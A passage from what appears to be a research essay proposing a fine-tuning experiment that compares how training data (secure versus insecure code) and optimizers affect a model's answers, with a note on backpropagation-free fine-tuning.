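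The missing experiment would not be especially difficult. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on either secure or insecure code, using SGD, Adam, Muon and Shampoo with several seeds for each. They would stop every run at the same training loss and ask each model the same questions unrelated to code. Comparing the answers across datasets would measure the effect of the data, and comparing them across optimizers would measure the effect of the update, in the same units.

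Fine-tuning also offers a way around the poor performance of biologically plausible rules, because a rule that could not train a capable model from scratch might still be able to adjust one that backpropagation had already trained. Malladi and colleagues showed in 2023 that large language models can be fine-tuned without any backward pass, by nudging all the weights at random and checking whether the loss improves. Their method still follows the gradient on average, and the model would keep whatever values backpropagation gave it in pretraining. A fine-tuning experiment would therefore show only whether a different rule changes what the model learns from the same new examples.
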